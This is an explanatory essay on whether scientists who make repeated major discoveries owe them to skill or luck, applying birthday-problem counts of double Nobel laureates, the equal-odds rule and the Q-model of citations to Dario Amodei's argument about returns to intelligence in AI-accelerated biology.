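# Skill and luck among repeat scientific discoverers, and what they show about returns to intelligence

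## The argument from repeat discoverers

A repeat discoverer is a scientist who has made more than one major discovery. Repeat discoverers are rare, and scholars who study science have long disagreed about whether to credit unusual ability, a good position, early fame, or luck. Luck here means the part of a result that varies from one piece of work to the next and that the scientist cannot reproduce. The disagreement now matters for forecasting AI. If ability explains the repeats, machines with more ability than people ought to make discoveries faster, but if luck explains them, that conclusion needs other support.

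Dario Amodei, a former biologist who runs the AI company Anthropic, made the argument most explicitly in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), where he estimates how fast biology would move with "powerful AI", meaning systems smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and running as millions of copies. He writes that perhaps one major discovery a year drives more than half of the progress in biology. Most of his examples are tools, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, cheap genome sequencing, and optogenetics, which lets researchers make a neuron fire by shining light on it. Very few researchers make these discoveries, "often the same people repeatedly, suggesting skill and not random search". He adds that many of the discoveries could have come years earlier and that the successful projects were often scrappy and had little money. He concludes that the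 rate of such discoveries could rise tenfold or more with many more talented, creative researchers. He argues that powerful AI would supply those researchers, and that biology would then make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten.

Amodei concludes that the *returns to intelligence* are high for these discoveries, adapting a phrase from economics. The return to labour or capital is the extra output from one more unit of it while everything else stays the same. In his example, an air force that is short of planes gains little from more pilots. Returns to intelligence are similarly how much faster or better someone does a task by being smarter, with the other inputs unchanged. By intelligence he means a general problem-solving ability that includes reasoning, learning, planning and creativity. If a scientist discovers twice as much as a rival because she has twice the staff, her record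 is not evidence about returns to intelligence, since the other inputs differ.

In the essay, Amodei lists tools but does not name any repeat discoverers. Two possible examples are Karl Deisseroth and Ed Boyden, who are usually credited with optogenetics. Deisseroth went on to develop CLARITY, a chemical treatment that makes brain tissue transparent (NASW, *Light-sensitive neurons and transparent brains*). Boyden's group also works on expansion microscopy, a way of imaging tissue at nanometre scale (MIT, *Edward Boyden*). Amodei mentions both of those tools in his section on neuroscience. So the pattern he describes exists, but these two people shared their first success, and it is easy to find two examples after the fact.

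The "tiny number of researchers" half of his sentence is almost no evidence of skill, because major discoveries are so rare that few people would make them even if luck alone decided who did. At one major discovery a year, even with five people behind each, a decade's discoveries would involve at most fifty of the world's biologists. Any evidence of skill has to come from the word "repeatedly".

### How concentrated scientific output is

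For papers, at least, the inequality is old news and well documented. In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka took the 6,891 senior authors who appeared in *Chemical Abstracts* between 1907 and 1916 and counted how many papers each had written. The number of authors fell off roughly with the square of the number of papers. In symbols, the fraction of authors with $n$ papers is

$$p(n) = \frac{n^{-a}}{\zeta(a)},$$

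where $a$ is close to 2 and $\zeta(a)$ is the sum $1 + 2^{-a} + 3^{-a} + \dots$, which makes the fractions add up to one. Depending on the exact value of $a$, the formula puts 57% to 61% of the authors at a single paper. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price made the pattern famous in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). For every 100 scientists with one paper in a career, in the figures that *A foundational text in scientometrics* (2023) takes from his book, there are 25 with two, about 11 with three and about six with four.

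Lotka's law is least reliable for the most prolific authors, which is where one would look for repeat discoverers. Bensman and Smolinsky (2017) found that Lotka had removed these authors from his data before fitting the curve. Smolinsky (2015), in *Discrete power law with exponential cutoff and Lotka's Law*, used the full counts and got a clearly better fit by adding a factor that halves about every 40 papers. The data include very productive chemists, one with 346 papers, but a plain inverse-power curve does not describe them well.

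*Top Research Performance Over Three Decades* (Kwiek and Roszka, 2024) followed 152,043 Polish scientists and their 587,558 articles from 1992 to 2021. The top 1% of scientists wrote about 10% of the papers and the top 10% wrote almost half. Those shares barely changed over the thirty years but varied considerably by discipline. In an earlier survey by Kwiek of 17,211 academics in eleven European systems, the top 10% also produced about half of the output. Older national studies found somewhat less concentration, with 20% of Norwegian scientists writing about half the papers and 12% of Italian scientists writing 35%. Price had guessed that output was much more concentrated, with half of a field's papers written by a number of people equal to the square root of its number of authors. In a field of 10,000, the top 1% would write half the papers, whereas in Poland the top 1% wrote about a tenth.

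The concentration looks greater for the most cited papers. John Ioannidis and colleagues counted some 15 million scientists who published anything between 1996 and 2011. About 1% published every year, and that 1% accounted for 40% of all papers and 87% of those with more than 1,000 citations. Nintil's *Newton hypothesis*, a blog review of whether a small elite drives science, uses these figures as evidence that it does. The figures may overstate the group's contribution, because heads of large laboratories sign much of what their laboratories publish and are probably common among scientists who publish every year.

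In a small example, sixteen scientists each finish one project, which starts with a value of 1 unit. The choice of problem, the instrument, the collaborators and the timing each either double or halve that value, and each scientist gets a different one of the sixteen possible combinations. The scientist for whom all four go well has 16 units. Four scientists have 4 units, six have 1, four have a quarter of a unit, and one has a sixteenth. The total is about 39 units, so one scientist holds 41% of it. The middle scientist has 1 unit, while the average is 2.4. Statisticians call a distribution like this *skewed* because a few very high values pull the average well above the middle.

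Counted in doublings instead of units, the sixteen scores take the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. They are symmetric around zero, which is the most common score. With many more factors they would approach the normal distribution, or bell curve. A quantity whose logarithm follows a bell curve has a *log-normal distribution*, which tends to appear wherever many independent factors multiply, whereas factors that add give an ordinary bell curve. The *standard deviation* measures how spread out the scores are, and is the square root of their average squared distance from the mean. Here the squared distances average 4, so the standard deviation is two doublings, and a scientist one standard deviation above the middle produces four times the middle value. On a bell curve about one person in six is at least that far up.

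Lotka's formula is a *power law*, which is also skewed but has an even longer tail than a log-normal curve. The two are hard to tell apart in real data. *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021), a review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, concluded that log-normal curves usually fit a bit better, and that knowing the share held by the top tenth or hundredth is more useful than knowing which curve fits.

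None of these shapes can separate skill from luck. In the example, if chance settles all four factors afresh for every project, the sixteen scientists are equals, and this year's winner has one chance in sixteen of getting all four right next time. If chance instead settles the factors once, at the start of a career, as lasting traits, the same person produces 16 units every time. The sixteen numbers for a single year are identical in both cases. 80,000 Hours makes the point with a lottery, where outcomes are very unequal although every ticket had the same chance. Only a second round of results can distinguish the two cases, so Amodei was right to rely on repetition rather than on how few the discoverers are.

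### Citations and prizes as yardsticks

Researchers who study major scientific successes mostly use citations (how many later papers refer to a given one) or prizes, because a count of papers is not a count of discoveries. Citations exist for millions of papers and agree fairly well with expert opinion. In the 1961 citation index, physicists who would win a Nobel Prize between then and 1965 had on average 62 citations each, while other scientists had 5.5. Jonathan and Stephen Cole, who published the comparison in 1972, noted that the prizes could not have inflated the winners' average because they had not yet been awarded. Prizes are useful for counting repeat discoverers because a committee of experts picks out a particular discovery and names the people responsible.

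Both yardsticks measure recognition. Kwiek and Roszka describe a test by Vincent Larivière and Yves Gingras, who found 4,532 pairs of identical papers that had appeared in two different journals. The copy in the more prestigious journal got twice as many citations as its twin, and quality cannot explain the gap because the text was the same. Scientists do not have equal access to those journals either. Kwiek and Roszka (2026) found in *Top performers and top journals* that the advantage of the most productive tenth over everyone else lay almost entirely in the top tier of journals. Some of that may follow from their method, which gives more weight to papers in prestigious journals when it measures productivity. Still, if the people already ahead publish mostly where papers collect extra citations, a citation count will make their later work look better than it is. MacRoberts and MacRoberts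 also argued against the Coles in the 1980s that scientists leave much of what influenced them out of their reference lists. Nintil thinks such omissions are now a small share of the total, which seems plausible for recent papers and less so for old ones.

Prizes and public credit can go to the wrong person, as in optogenetics. Boyden shone light on a neuron in a dish in August 2004 and recorded the electrical response. Zhuo-Hua Pan of Wayne State University had done the same with neurons from the retina about six months earlier, according to The Scientist's *The History of Optogenetics Revised*, which relays an investigation by STAT News. Boyden and Deisseroth published in 2005, and their paper had more than 2,100 citations by the time the story came out. Scientific American's *He May Have Invented One of Neuroscience's Biggest Advances* describes the pair as rock stars of science with tens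 of millions in grants, and Pan as someone the reader has never heard of. A tally of credited discoveries would give Boyden and Deisseroth one each for optogenetics and Pan none. It would also overstate how often scientists make repeat discoveries if famous scientists attract credit that belongs to others, a tendency the sociologist Robert Merton described in 1968 and named the *Matthew effect*.

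### The chain of inference

The argument from "the same people repeatedly" to "smarter AI would speed discovery up greatly" has six steps, which Amodei compresses into a few sentences.

1. Scientists repeat more often than luck would lead one to expect. With enough people at work, some of them making far more attempts than others, chance alone will hand a few of them two or three successes.
2. The excess comes from a *lasting personal factor*, something that keeps one scientist's results above another's across a career. It might come from the first success instead, if that success brings money, students and attention that make a second one likelier. Sociologists call this process *cumulative advantage*.
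3. The lasting factor is skill, in the sense of something the scientist would take along to another post with other resources. A permanent position at a rich institute lasts too.
4. The skill is of a kind AI can have. Reasoning and wide reading plausibly are. Good hands at the bench, a gift for attracting collaborators, or the stubbornness to sit through ten years of rejected grant applications may matter as much, and Amodei's definition of intelligence does not obviously include them.
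5. More of this skill than any human has would still help. The record of human scientists covers only the human range, and the benefit could flatten out just above it.
6. Other inputs do not become the limit. Cells grow at their own speed however clever the person watching them. Amodei has a list of such constraints, and they are his reason for expecting a tenfold speed-up and not a hundredfold one.

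Each step can fail even if all the others hold. Great scientists might have a real, portable skill that consists mostly of judging people, or they might be as brilliant as they seem and still spend most of their time waiting for mice to age. If each step has an 80% chance of holding given the ones before it, the whole chain has about a 26% chance. This is a crude way to judge the forecast, because most of the steps can be partly true and Amodei has other arguments for high returns to intelligence, but it shows how much his one sentence about repetition leaves to be established.

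Evidence for one step of the argument is often used to support another. Kwiek and Roszka report that 66% of top-performing French physicists were still top performers over a twelve-year study, and that 35% of top performers in Italy remained so for ten years. Both figures are far above the 10% or so expected if top performers were picked at random each time, so some advantage lasts or accumulates. But either talent or a good position could produce these figures, and they measure output, which is very different from major discoveries.

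Only some versions of the forecast need the fifth step. Amodei's tenfold claim is about having many more talented researchers, and a million copies of a mind as good as the best living biologist would satisfy it without exceeding the human range. He seems less sure about the gains beyond that. In an interview with the columnist Ross Douthat, quoted in the LessWrong discussion of *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence*, he doubted that in some areas a "Machine God" would do much better than 100 million lesser minds. A reader could accept large returns to more good researchers and small returns to smarter ones, and the evidence from repeat discoverers would fit that view.

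The forecast could also hold if discovery turns out to be mostly luck. If every attempt, by anyone, has one chance in a thousand of producing a major discovery, a laboratory that makes ten attempts a year will wait a century on average. An AI system that makes a thousand attempts a year will wait one year, with no more insight per attempt. The size of this advantage depends on what an attempt requires. Millions of copies of the system can make more attempts when the work is reading, reasoning or computing, as in a search through published results for a connection nobody has noticed. But if each attempt takes six months of work on live animals, the limit is *experiment throughput*, the number of experiments that the available staff, equipment and computing power can complete in a given time. Amodei acknowledges this in a parenthesis, writing that random search "might suggest lengthy experiments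 are the limiting factor".

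## Counting the repeats that luck alone would produce

Checking the first step of the argument requires an estimate of how many repeats luck alone would produce. A researcher first lists the major discoveries without looking at who made them, then defines the pool as everyone who had a real chance of making a discovery of that kind. Only then does the researcher look up the names, count the repeats, and compare the count with the number expected if the discoveries had been spread across the pool at random. The order matters because people who already know the names can trim the list or the pool, without meaning to, until the repeats look as striking as they hoped.

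### Counting pairs

Suppose $K$ discoveries land on $N$ equally able people, each discovery independently of the rest. Take any two discoveries. Whoever made one of them, the chance that the same person made the other is $1/N$. To count the pairs, match each of the $K$ discoveries with the $K-1$ others, then halve the result, because this matches every pair twice. The expected number of same-person pairs is the number of pairs times the chance for each:

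$$E = \frac{K(K-1)}{2N}$$

The pairs overlap, but the calculation still holds because averages add even when the quantities averaged depend on each other. A person with two discoveries counts as one pair, and a person with three counts as three.

Counting the repeats that luck alone would produce is a birthday problem, with discoveries as the guests and scientists as the days. Twenty-three guests form 253 pairs, so with 365 days the expected number of shared birthdays, $E$, is 253/365, or about 0.7. DasGupta (2005) explains in *The matching, birthday and the strong birthday problem* that the number of shared birthdays roughly follows a Poisson distribution, the usual curve for counts of rare events, so the chance of none is about $e^{-E}$. For 23 guests, this gives a 50.0% chance of at least one shared birthday, close to the exact 50.7%.

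Now take 50 discoveries, which at Amodei's rate of one a year is half a century of biology. They form 1,225 pairs.

| Who could have made the 50 discoveries | Expected same-person pairs | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 equally able researchers | 0.02 | 2% |
| 5,000 equally able researchers | 0.25 | 22% |
| 500 equally able heads of well-equipped laboratories | 2.5 | 92% |

How surprising it is to find two repeat discoverers depends on how many people could have made the discoveries, even if the discoverers themselves are the same. With 50,000 people, the probability of two repeat discoverers by luck alone is about 3 in 10,000. With 500, luck alone would produce slightly more than two on average.

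The chance of a repeat also depends on whether one asks about a particular person or about anybody. The teaching notes *Lecture 5* give the example of a class of 85 students, where the chance that someone shares your birthday is only 21%, but some pair almost certainly shares one. With 500 laboratories, a discoverer picked from the list in advance has about a 9% chance of appearing on it again, while the chance that somebody appears twice is 92%. People who notice Deisseroth because he has done two remarkable things, and then ask how likely that was for him, are using the 9% when they should use the 92%.

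Three discoveries by one person are much better evidence of skill than two. According to DasGupta, a party needs 88 guests for an even chance that three share a birthday, but only 23 for an even chance that two do. If 50 discoveries were spread at random among 500 equally able scientists, the expected number of sets of three by the same person would be only about 0.08.

### When chances are unequal

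Let $p_i$ be the chance that person $i$ makes any given discovery, so that the $p_i$ add up to one. Both discoveries in a pair go to person $i$ with probability $p_i^2$, so the chance that one person made both is the sum of all the $p_i^2$. The average of the $p_i$ is $1/N$. The average of their squares is the square of that average plus the variance, which is the standard deviation squared. Write CV, the coefficient of variation, for the standard deviation divided by the average. The variance is then $\text{CV}^2/N^2$, the average square is $(1+\text{CV}^2)/N^2$, and adding up $N$ of them gives $(1+\text{CV}^2)/N$. So

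$$E = \frac{K(K-1)}{2N}\,(1+\text{CV}^2).$$

A square cannot be negative, so any inequality raises the expected number of repeats. If the sixteen scientists of the earlier example kept their factors for life, and their chances of a discovery were proportional to their output, the multiplier would be 3.4. DasGupta gives a case where the multiplier is 2, in which the total probability is divided at random at the start, with every possible division equally likely. Seventeen guests are then enough for an even chance of a shared birthday.

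A more lopsided case combines the two pools in the table. Suppose 500 of 50,000 researchers each have a hundred times the chance of anyone else. Those 500 make half of the discoveries, so they account for both discoveries in a quarter of all pairs, and the expected number of repeats is 0.6. The multiplier is about 25. Dividing the pool by the multiplier gives the *effective pool*, the number of researchers with equal chances who would produce the same expected number of repeats. Here it is a little under 2,000.

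Restricting the pool to 500 laboratories means assuming that the other 49,500 researchers had no chance. Anyone who explains the repeats away by saying that only rich laboratories could compete therefore accepts that chances were unequal and attributes the inequality to money.

### Scientists with two Nobel Prizes

The Nobel Prizes in physics, chemistry and medicine are close to a list fixed in advance, because committees chose the winners one year at a time, with no thought of counting repeats. Four people have won two of them: Marie Curie (physics 1903, chemistry 1911), John Bardeen (physics 1956 and 1972), Frederick Sanger (chemistry 1958 and 1980) and Barry Sharpless (chemistry 2001 and 2022). Linus Pauling also won two Nobel Prizes, but his second was for peace. The six science laureates of October 2026, listed in Laboratory News' *Nobel Prizes 2026 science winners named* (2026), were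 all first-time winners.

Each person's share in a prize counts here as one award. *All Nobel Prizes in Physics* records 230 awards up to 2025, and *All Nobel Prizes in Physiology or Medicine* records 232. For chemistry, the Davidson Institute counted 191 up to 2022, and nine more chemists won from 2023 to 2025. The six awards from 2026 bring the total to 668, which can be paired in 222,778 ways.

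Shared prizes require a small correction, since two people who share a prize cannot be the same person. *Facts on the Nobel Prize in Physics* lists 32 physics prizes with two winners and 38 with three, which makes 146 pairs that cannot be repeats. Even if every science prize since 1901 had gone to three people, there would be only about 1,100 such pairs, half a percent of the total.

Careers matter much more, because nobody who won in 1905 could win again in 1995. Suppose a scientist is in the running for $L$ years. If the first award comes at a random point in those years, the chance that the winner is still in the running $d$ years later is $1-d/L$. With $L=40$, a pair of awards ten years apart counts as three-quarters of a pair, and a pair twenty years apart as half. Spread the awards evenly at $r$ a year over $T$ years, let $M$ be the number of people in the running at any one time, and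 add up the weighted pairs:

$$E = \frac{r^2}{M}\left(\frac{TL}{2}-\frac{L^2}{6}\right)$$

With $T=126$ and $r=5.3$, this comes to about $63{,}000/M$. Actual awards are concentrated in recent decades, when committees split more prizes, which raises the figure a little.

Luck alone would therefore produce about four repeats among roughly 16,000 scientists with equal chances of discovery. Because four is a small count, any effective pool between about 6,000 and 58,000 fits it tolerably well. If the real pool averaged 100,000 scientists, luck among equals would give 0.6 repeats, and the odds against seeing four or more would be about 250 to 1. To raise the expected number from 0.6 to four, inequality among scientists would have to multiply it by about 6, slightly less than a log-normal distribution with a standard deviation of two doublings would. This is real inequality, but not so much that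 a handful of people make all the discoveries.

All this depends on $M$, which nobody knows. Researchers have tried to identify who was in the running. *Why it has become more difficult to predict Nobel Prize winners* (2008) uses the recorded nominees in physics and chemistry from 1901 to 1945. For the economics prize, *The Process and Dynamics of the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economics, 1969-2026* (2026) lists the eligible candidates each year, estimates each one's chance of winning, and subtracts the chance they would have had if the committee had drawn lots. Among those who never won, fellows of the Econometric Society and holders of the Walker Medal tended to have better odds. But nominees and candidates are already eminent, so using them as the pool leaves out the largest inequality, which is between them and everyone else.

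Amodei's claim is about biology, and no one has won the medicine prize twice. Its 235 awards should yield about 7,800 divided by $M$ repeats, so the absence of any is hard to reconcile with an effective pool $M$ much below 2,600. Sanger's two chemistry prizes partly make up for this, since they were for working out the structure of insulin and for a method of reading DNA, which is the kind of tool Amodei has in mind.

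### Hindsight, credit and prize rules

The Nobel count avoids the most serious error, which is drawing up the list in hindsight. Suppose fifty people each made one major discovery and one middling advance. Someone compiling a list from memory includes all fifty major discoveries, plus five of the middling advances because the people behind them are famous. The list then has 55 entries and five repeats, whereas luck in a pool of 50,000 would produce 0.03 repeats on average. All five repeats result from how the list was compiled. The examples of Deisseroth and Boyden have this weakness, since CLARITY and expansion microscopy come to mind partly because optogenetics made their inventors famous. Splitting one discovery into two also adds false repeats, for instance by listing light-controlled neurons in a dish separately from light-controlled neurons in a living animal. A better list would come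 from a source that describes discoveries without their discoverers, such as textbook chapters with the names removed.

Crediting discoveries to laboratory heads also raises the number of repeats expected from luck alone. If 50,000 equally able researchers work in laboratories of ten, and each discovery is credited to the laboratory's head, only 5,000 people can receive credit. The expected number of repeats among 50 discoveries then rises tenfold, from about 0.025 to 0.25. Nobel rules also concentrate credit, since at most three people can share a prize. According to Hatton (2026), in *2026 Nobel Prizes*, Francis Halzen alone won the 2026 physics prize for his part in the IceCube observatory, which has 5,160 light sensors in a cubic kilometre of Antarctic ice.

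The 2026 medicine prize went to Deisseroth, Peter Hegemann and Georg Nagel for optogenetics. Hegemann and Nagel had found the light-sensitive channel in a green alga. The committee left out Boyden and Pan. A tally based on Nobel Prizes would therefore not credit Boyden with optogenetics, and expansion microscopy could at most count as his first discovery.

Prize committees may also hold the count down. The statutes allow a second award, and four people have received one, but a committee that prefers new names would leave some repeat discoverers with one medal. If former winners had only half the chance they deserved, fair judging would have produced about eight repeat winners instead of four. Scientific American's *Physics Nobel Prizes and second acts* argues that Niels Bohr, who already had a prize, deserved a share of the one for nuclear fission, which went to Otto Hahn. Nomination records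 stay closed for fifty years, so nobody can check whether today's committees favor new names.

Counting every kind of prize would not solve the problem, because a scientist can win several for the same work. *The Scientific Prize Network Predicts Who Pushes the Boundaries of Science* (2018) found that 74% of 2,034 prizewinners belonged to a single network of advisers, students and co-authors. Winners of one prize also often go on to win particular others.

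### Different numbers of attempts

People also differ in how many attempts they make. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton has argued since the 1970s that this accounts for much of the inequality in scientific success. On his account, known as the *equal-odds rule*, a scientist's hits are on average a constant fraction of everything the scientist publishes:

$$H = \rho\,T$$

where $T$ is the number of papers, $H$ the number of hits and $\rho$ the hit rate. His slides *Creativity in Science* (2015) accordingly reject the familiar division of scientists into mass producers and perfectionists. The reasoning in *Scientific Creativity* is that a creative idea has to be original, useful and surprising all at once. These qualities multiply, so an idea that lacks one of them is worth nothing, and most ideas lack at least one. Scientists who want more good ideas must therefore put up with proportionately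 more bad ones.

If every paper had the same chance of being a major discovery, the unequal output that Kwiek and Roszka found in Poland would make the multiplier $1+\text{CV}^2$ in the pair formula about 3, or somewhat more after allowing for differences within the top 1% and the top 10%. For 50 discoveries and 50,000 researchers, that raises the expected number of repeats from 0.02 to about 0.07. On these numbers, unequal output makes repeats more likely, but not by enough to explain a striking set of them as luck. Attempts at a new laboratory tool may be much more concentrated among a few researchers than papers are, which would make the multiplier larger.

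The evidence for equal odds within a single career is good. *And, not or* compared adjacent years in the careers of members of the US National Academy of Sciences. In years when members published more, their most cited paper tended to do better and their least cited paper worse, while the average and the median did not change. Rolling more dice likewise tends to raise the highest roll and lower the lowest without changing the average. *Success and luck in creative careers* (Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra, 2019) used the records of 1.2 million scientists, along with film directors, musicians and novelists, and found that each work in a career was equally likely to be the biggest hit.

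Comparisons between scientists are less clear-cut, partly because the equal-odds rule has two versions. In Simonton's version, scientists may have different hit rates as long as the rate does not rise or fall with output. According to *Quantity and Quality in Scientific Productivity*, this implies that number of papers and average quality should be uncorrelated, and that total quality should vary most among the most prolific scientists. A plot of hits against papers would then fan out to the right. In the strict version, everyone has the same hit rate. *Strict Equal Odds* (2020) calculates how much scatter this would produce, and any more than that counts against pure luck. Lasting differences in scientists' ability to pick problems would violate the strict version but could still fit Simonton's.

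Critics say that even his weaker version fails. *Quantity and/or Quality?* found that in most fields the number of highly cited papers rises in proportion to output or faster. Simonton predicts a proportional rise, but a faster one means that prolific scientists have better hit rates. *Testing the trade-off between productivity and quality in research activities* (2018) also linked higher productivity with higher quality in three analyses, one of which compared the most productive tenth of scientists with the rest. Both papers rely on citations, though, so reputation could explain part of the better hit rate. *Not Quite Equal Odds* found that the link between the number and quality of people's ideas depended on openness to experience, a personality trait. That finding comes from short idea-generation exercises, which are very different from ten years of laboratory work.

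*Quality versus quantity in scientific impact* (2014) allows for the number of attempts an individual scientist makes by building artificial "clones", each with the same number of papers in the same years and subjects. Each of a clone's papers gets the citation count of a randomly chosen paper from the same year and discipline. The scientist's score is the share of clones whose record is no better than the real one. Clones of a scientist who publishes a great deal of ordinary work will do just as well as the scientist, so a very high score reflects something other than the number of papers. Janosov and colleagues take this further with the Q-model, which gives each scientist a personal multiplier.

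### Same repeats, different causes

Even a perfect count of repeat discoverers would not show whether early success raised their later chances or their chances were unequal from the start. An urn can model the first case. It starts with one ball for each scientist. For each discovery, a ball is drawn at random, the scientist named on it gets the credit, and the ball goes back with a second one bearing the same name. A scientist's first success therefore doubles their chance of the next. DasGupta reports that the statisticians Persi Diaconis and Susan Holmes used an urn of this kind, called a Pólya urn, to derive the results for unequal chances. The urn produces the same sequences of names, with the same probabilities, as a model in which each scientist's chance is set at random at the start, unequally, and never changes. In both cases, the expected number of repeats is twice that of a lottery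 in which everyone's chance stays equal.

In the urn model, scientists have equal chances until one of them gets lucky. A list of discoverers, however long, can't distinguish this from a model in which scientists' chances differ from the start and never change. An excess of repeats does show that chances were unequal by the time of the second discovery. Skill, a rich laboratory, a larger output or the Matthew effect could each have made them unequal, and the formula doesn't distinguish among these causes.

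## Estimating luck and a lasting personal factor with the Q-model

Four double laureates in 126 years are too few to separate lasting differences between scientists from luck with any precision, but a physicist may publish a hundred papers in a career. If something lasting sets her apart, it should affect how often all of them are cited, not only the one or two best known. Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016) used this idea in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* to split a paper's success into a part that belongs to the scientist, which they call $Q$, and a part that changes from paper to paper.

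The researchers started with the 236,884 physicists who published in the *Physical Review* journals between 1893 and 2010. They kept the 2,887 who had published for at least 20 years, with at least ten papers and at least one every five years. They measured a paper's impact by the number of citations it received in its first ten years. Only citations from other *Physical Review* papers counted, so the numbers look low, and just one physicist in twenty wrote a paper that reached 200. The researchers then checked their results on 24,630 Google Scholar profiles in biology, chemistry, economics and three other fields.

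### The random-impact rule

Most of the 2,887 physicists published their most cited paper within 20 years of their first. To test whether this was because young scientists are more creative, Sinatra and colleagues randomly reassigned each physicist's citation counts among that physicist's papers, leaving the publication dates unchanged. The best papers came just as early in the shuffled careers as in the real ones. The peak therefore comes early because physicists publish most of their papers in those years. Wang and Barabási (2021), in *The Science of Science*, compare a career to drawing cards from a shuffled pack, quickly at first and slowly later, so that the ace tends to turn up early.

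A scientist's biggest hit is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order of their papers. This pattern is called the *random-impact rule*, and Janosov and colleagues later found it in film and music too. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for the first paper he published, while John Fenn published his prize-winning work after Yale had forced him to retire. The papers that followed a physicist's biggest hit also drew no more citations on average than the papers before it, which counts against the idea that one hit lifts everything after it. However, Wang and Barabási report "hot streaks", in which a scientist's best papers cluster together.

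The clearest exceptions are people chosen by a committee. Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Tenure and Research Trajectories*, followed 12,611 American academics through the award of tenure and found that their most cited paper tended to come before the decision. Researchers outside the tenure track, analysed the same way, fitted the rule. Tripodi and colleagues think the deadline brings out people's best work. But tenure committees also favour candidates who have just had a hit, which would produce some of the same pattern even if nobody's work changed. Nobel laureates' prizewinning papers come early too. Wang and Barabási attribute this to the ban on posthumous prizes, since people who do their great work late may die before they can be awarded one. The laureates' other top papers fall at random.

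### Why one lottery for everyone fails

Sinatra and colleagues built a comparison model in which every paper by every physicist has the same chance of becoming a hit. The model gives each physicist their real number of papers and draws each paper's citations at random from a single distribution. It reproduces the random-impact rule, that a scientist's best paper can come at any time, because random draws have no order. But it underestimates the biggest hits of prolific physicists, even after accounting for their larger number of papers, and those of physicists whose other papers do well.

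Simkin (2021), in *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact*, found a mistake in the graph that compares a physicist's best paper with the rest. The group drew the lottery's curve by averaging the other papers for a given top paper, but it should have averaged the top papers for a given level of the others. When Simkin redid the calculation on simulated careers, the lottery still fitted worse than the Q-model, but by much less than the original graph suggests. The evidence from prolific physicists does not depend on that curve.

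### Splitting a paper's citations into Q and luck

The Q-model says that a paper's citations $c$ are the product of two numbers:

$$c = Q\,p, \qquad \log c = \log Q + \log p$$

Here $p$ is the potential of the project, which the scientist draws afresh each time from a distribution that is the same for everyone, and $Q$ is what she makes of it. A project with a potential of 20 gets 60 citations from a physicist with a $Q$ of 3 and 30 from one with a $Q$ of 1.5. Taking logarithms (natural ones throughout) turns the product into a sum, and the luck in a sum averages out. For a scientist with many papers, the estimate is

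$$Q = e^{\langle \log c \rangle - \mu_p}$$

where $\langle \log c \rangle$ is the average of the logarithms of her citation counts and $\mu_p = 0.92$ is the average of $\log p$ over everyone's projects.

Because the formula averages logarithms, one blockbuster paper raises $Q$ much less than it raises average citations. Suppose Anna has ten papers with 20 citations each, and Ben has nine papers with 10 citations each and one with 1,000. Ben averages 109 citations per paper and Anna averages 20, but Anna's $Q$ is 8.0 and Ben's is 6.3. Whether Anna should rank higher depends on what one wants to know. Ben looks more like a discoverer, but his record so far gives less reason to expect his next paper to be highly cited.

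Sinatra and colleagues then found the spreads of $Q$ and luck that made the observed citations most probable. The variance was 0.93 for $\log p$, the luck term, and 0.21 for $\log Q$, with no correlation between the two. (The graph captions label 0.95 and 0.46 as variances, but they are standard deviations.) The variances add up to 1.14, so $Q$ accounts for 0.21/1.14, or about 18%, of the variance in the log citations of a single paper, and luck for the other 82%. A physicist one standard deviation higher in $\log Q$ gets 1.6 times the usual citations for the same project, while a project one standard deviation higher in $\log p$ gets 2.6 times.

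The group concludes from the zero correlation that all scientists draw their projects from the same pool. The fit can't support this conclusion, because if a physicist reliably picks better problems than her colleagues, her papers do better on average and the formula puts that whole advantage into $Q$. Better evidence for a common pool is that, once each paper's citations are divided by its author's $Q$, the spread looks about the same at every level of $Q$. But the group drew most of those curves by pooling the papers of physicists with equal $Q$, so the curves might not reveal a minority who habitually take risks and have more flops and more hits than their average suggests. Some repeat discoverers may be risk-takers of this kind.

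They also say that $Q$ is only slightly associated with productivity, because their covariance is just 0.09. But dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives a correlation of 0.34, which is not slight. Prolific physicists have somewhat better papers, contrary to Simonton's version of the equal-odds rule.

### A small share of the variance and a large gap at the top

The personal factor's 18 percent share describes typical papers. Major discoveries are extreme ones, so the share is a misleading reason to dismiss the personal factor when explaining them.

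The median physicist gets 18 times her typical paper's citations about once in 740 papers, since that takes luck three standard deviations above the middle of a bell curve. For a physicist two standard deviations up in $Q$, about the top one in 44, a typical paper already gets 2.5 times as many citations as the median physicist's. She therefore needs luck to supply only a factor of 7.2 to reach the same level. That is 2.05 standard deviations and happens in one paper in 50, or 15 times as often as for the median physicist.

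| How rare the hit is among all papers | Median physicist | Physicist two standard deviations up in $Q$ | Ratio | How much likelier a hit is for another paper by the author of a hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 300 | 1 in 740 papers | 1 in 50 papers | 15 | 4.2 times |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 3,200 papers | 1 in 150 papers | 22 | 6 times |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 52,000 papers | 1 in 1,300 papers | 40 | 12 times |

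The last column compares another paper by someone who wrote a hit with a paper picked at random. Hits come disproportionately from people with a high $Q$, so a hit is evidence that its author is one of them. The figures are the multiplier $1+\text{CV}^2$ from the formula for counting pairs, assuming all scientists write the same number of papers.

These multipliers can be compared with the Nobel record. If prizewinning work is one paper in 10,000, the multiplier is 12, and with 100,000 scientists in the running it would raise the expected number of double laureates from 0.6 to between seven and eight. The actual number is four, which is a little low but not surprising. Prizewinning work is probably rarer than that, though. At one paper in a million the multiplier is nearly 50, which implies about 30 double laureates. To explain the gap, either the pool was nearer a million, or committees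 pass over people who have already won, or the model's bell curves stop describing scientists that far out. The curves may well fail there, because they were fitted to ordinary physics papers.

It also matters how much a record reveals about the person behind it. *Reliability* is the share of the variance in a measured average that comes from real differences between people. For $n$ papers it is

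$$\frac{0.21}{0.21 + 0.93/n}$$

As a measure of $Q$, one paper has a reliability of 0.18, five have 0.53, twenty have 0.82 and fifty have 0.92. If all we know about a physicist is that one of her papers, picked at random, got 18 times the typical number of citations, the best guess is that her $Q$ is only 1.7 times the typical value and that luck supplied the remaining factor of more than ten. Her next paper will probably get an ordinary number of citations. One famous success is therefore weak evidence of skill, which is why the 15-fold gap in the table does not contradict the modest 18%.

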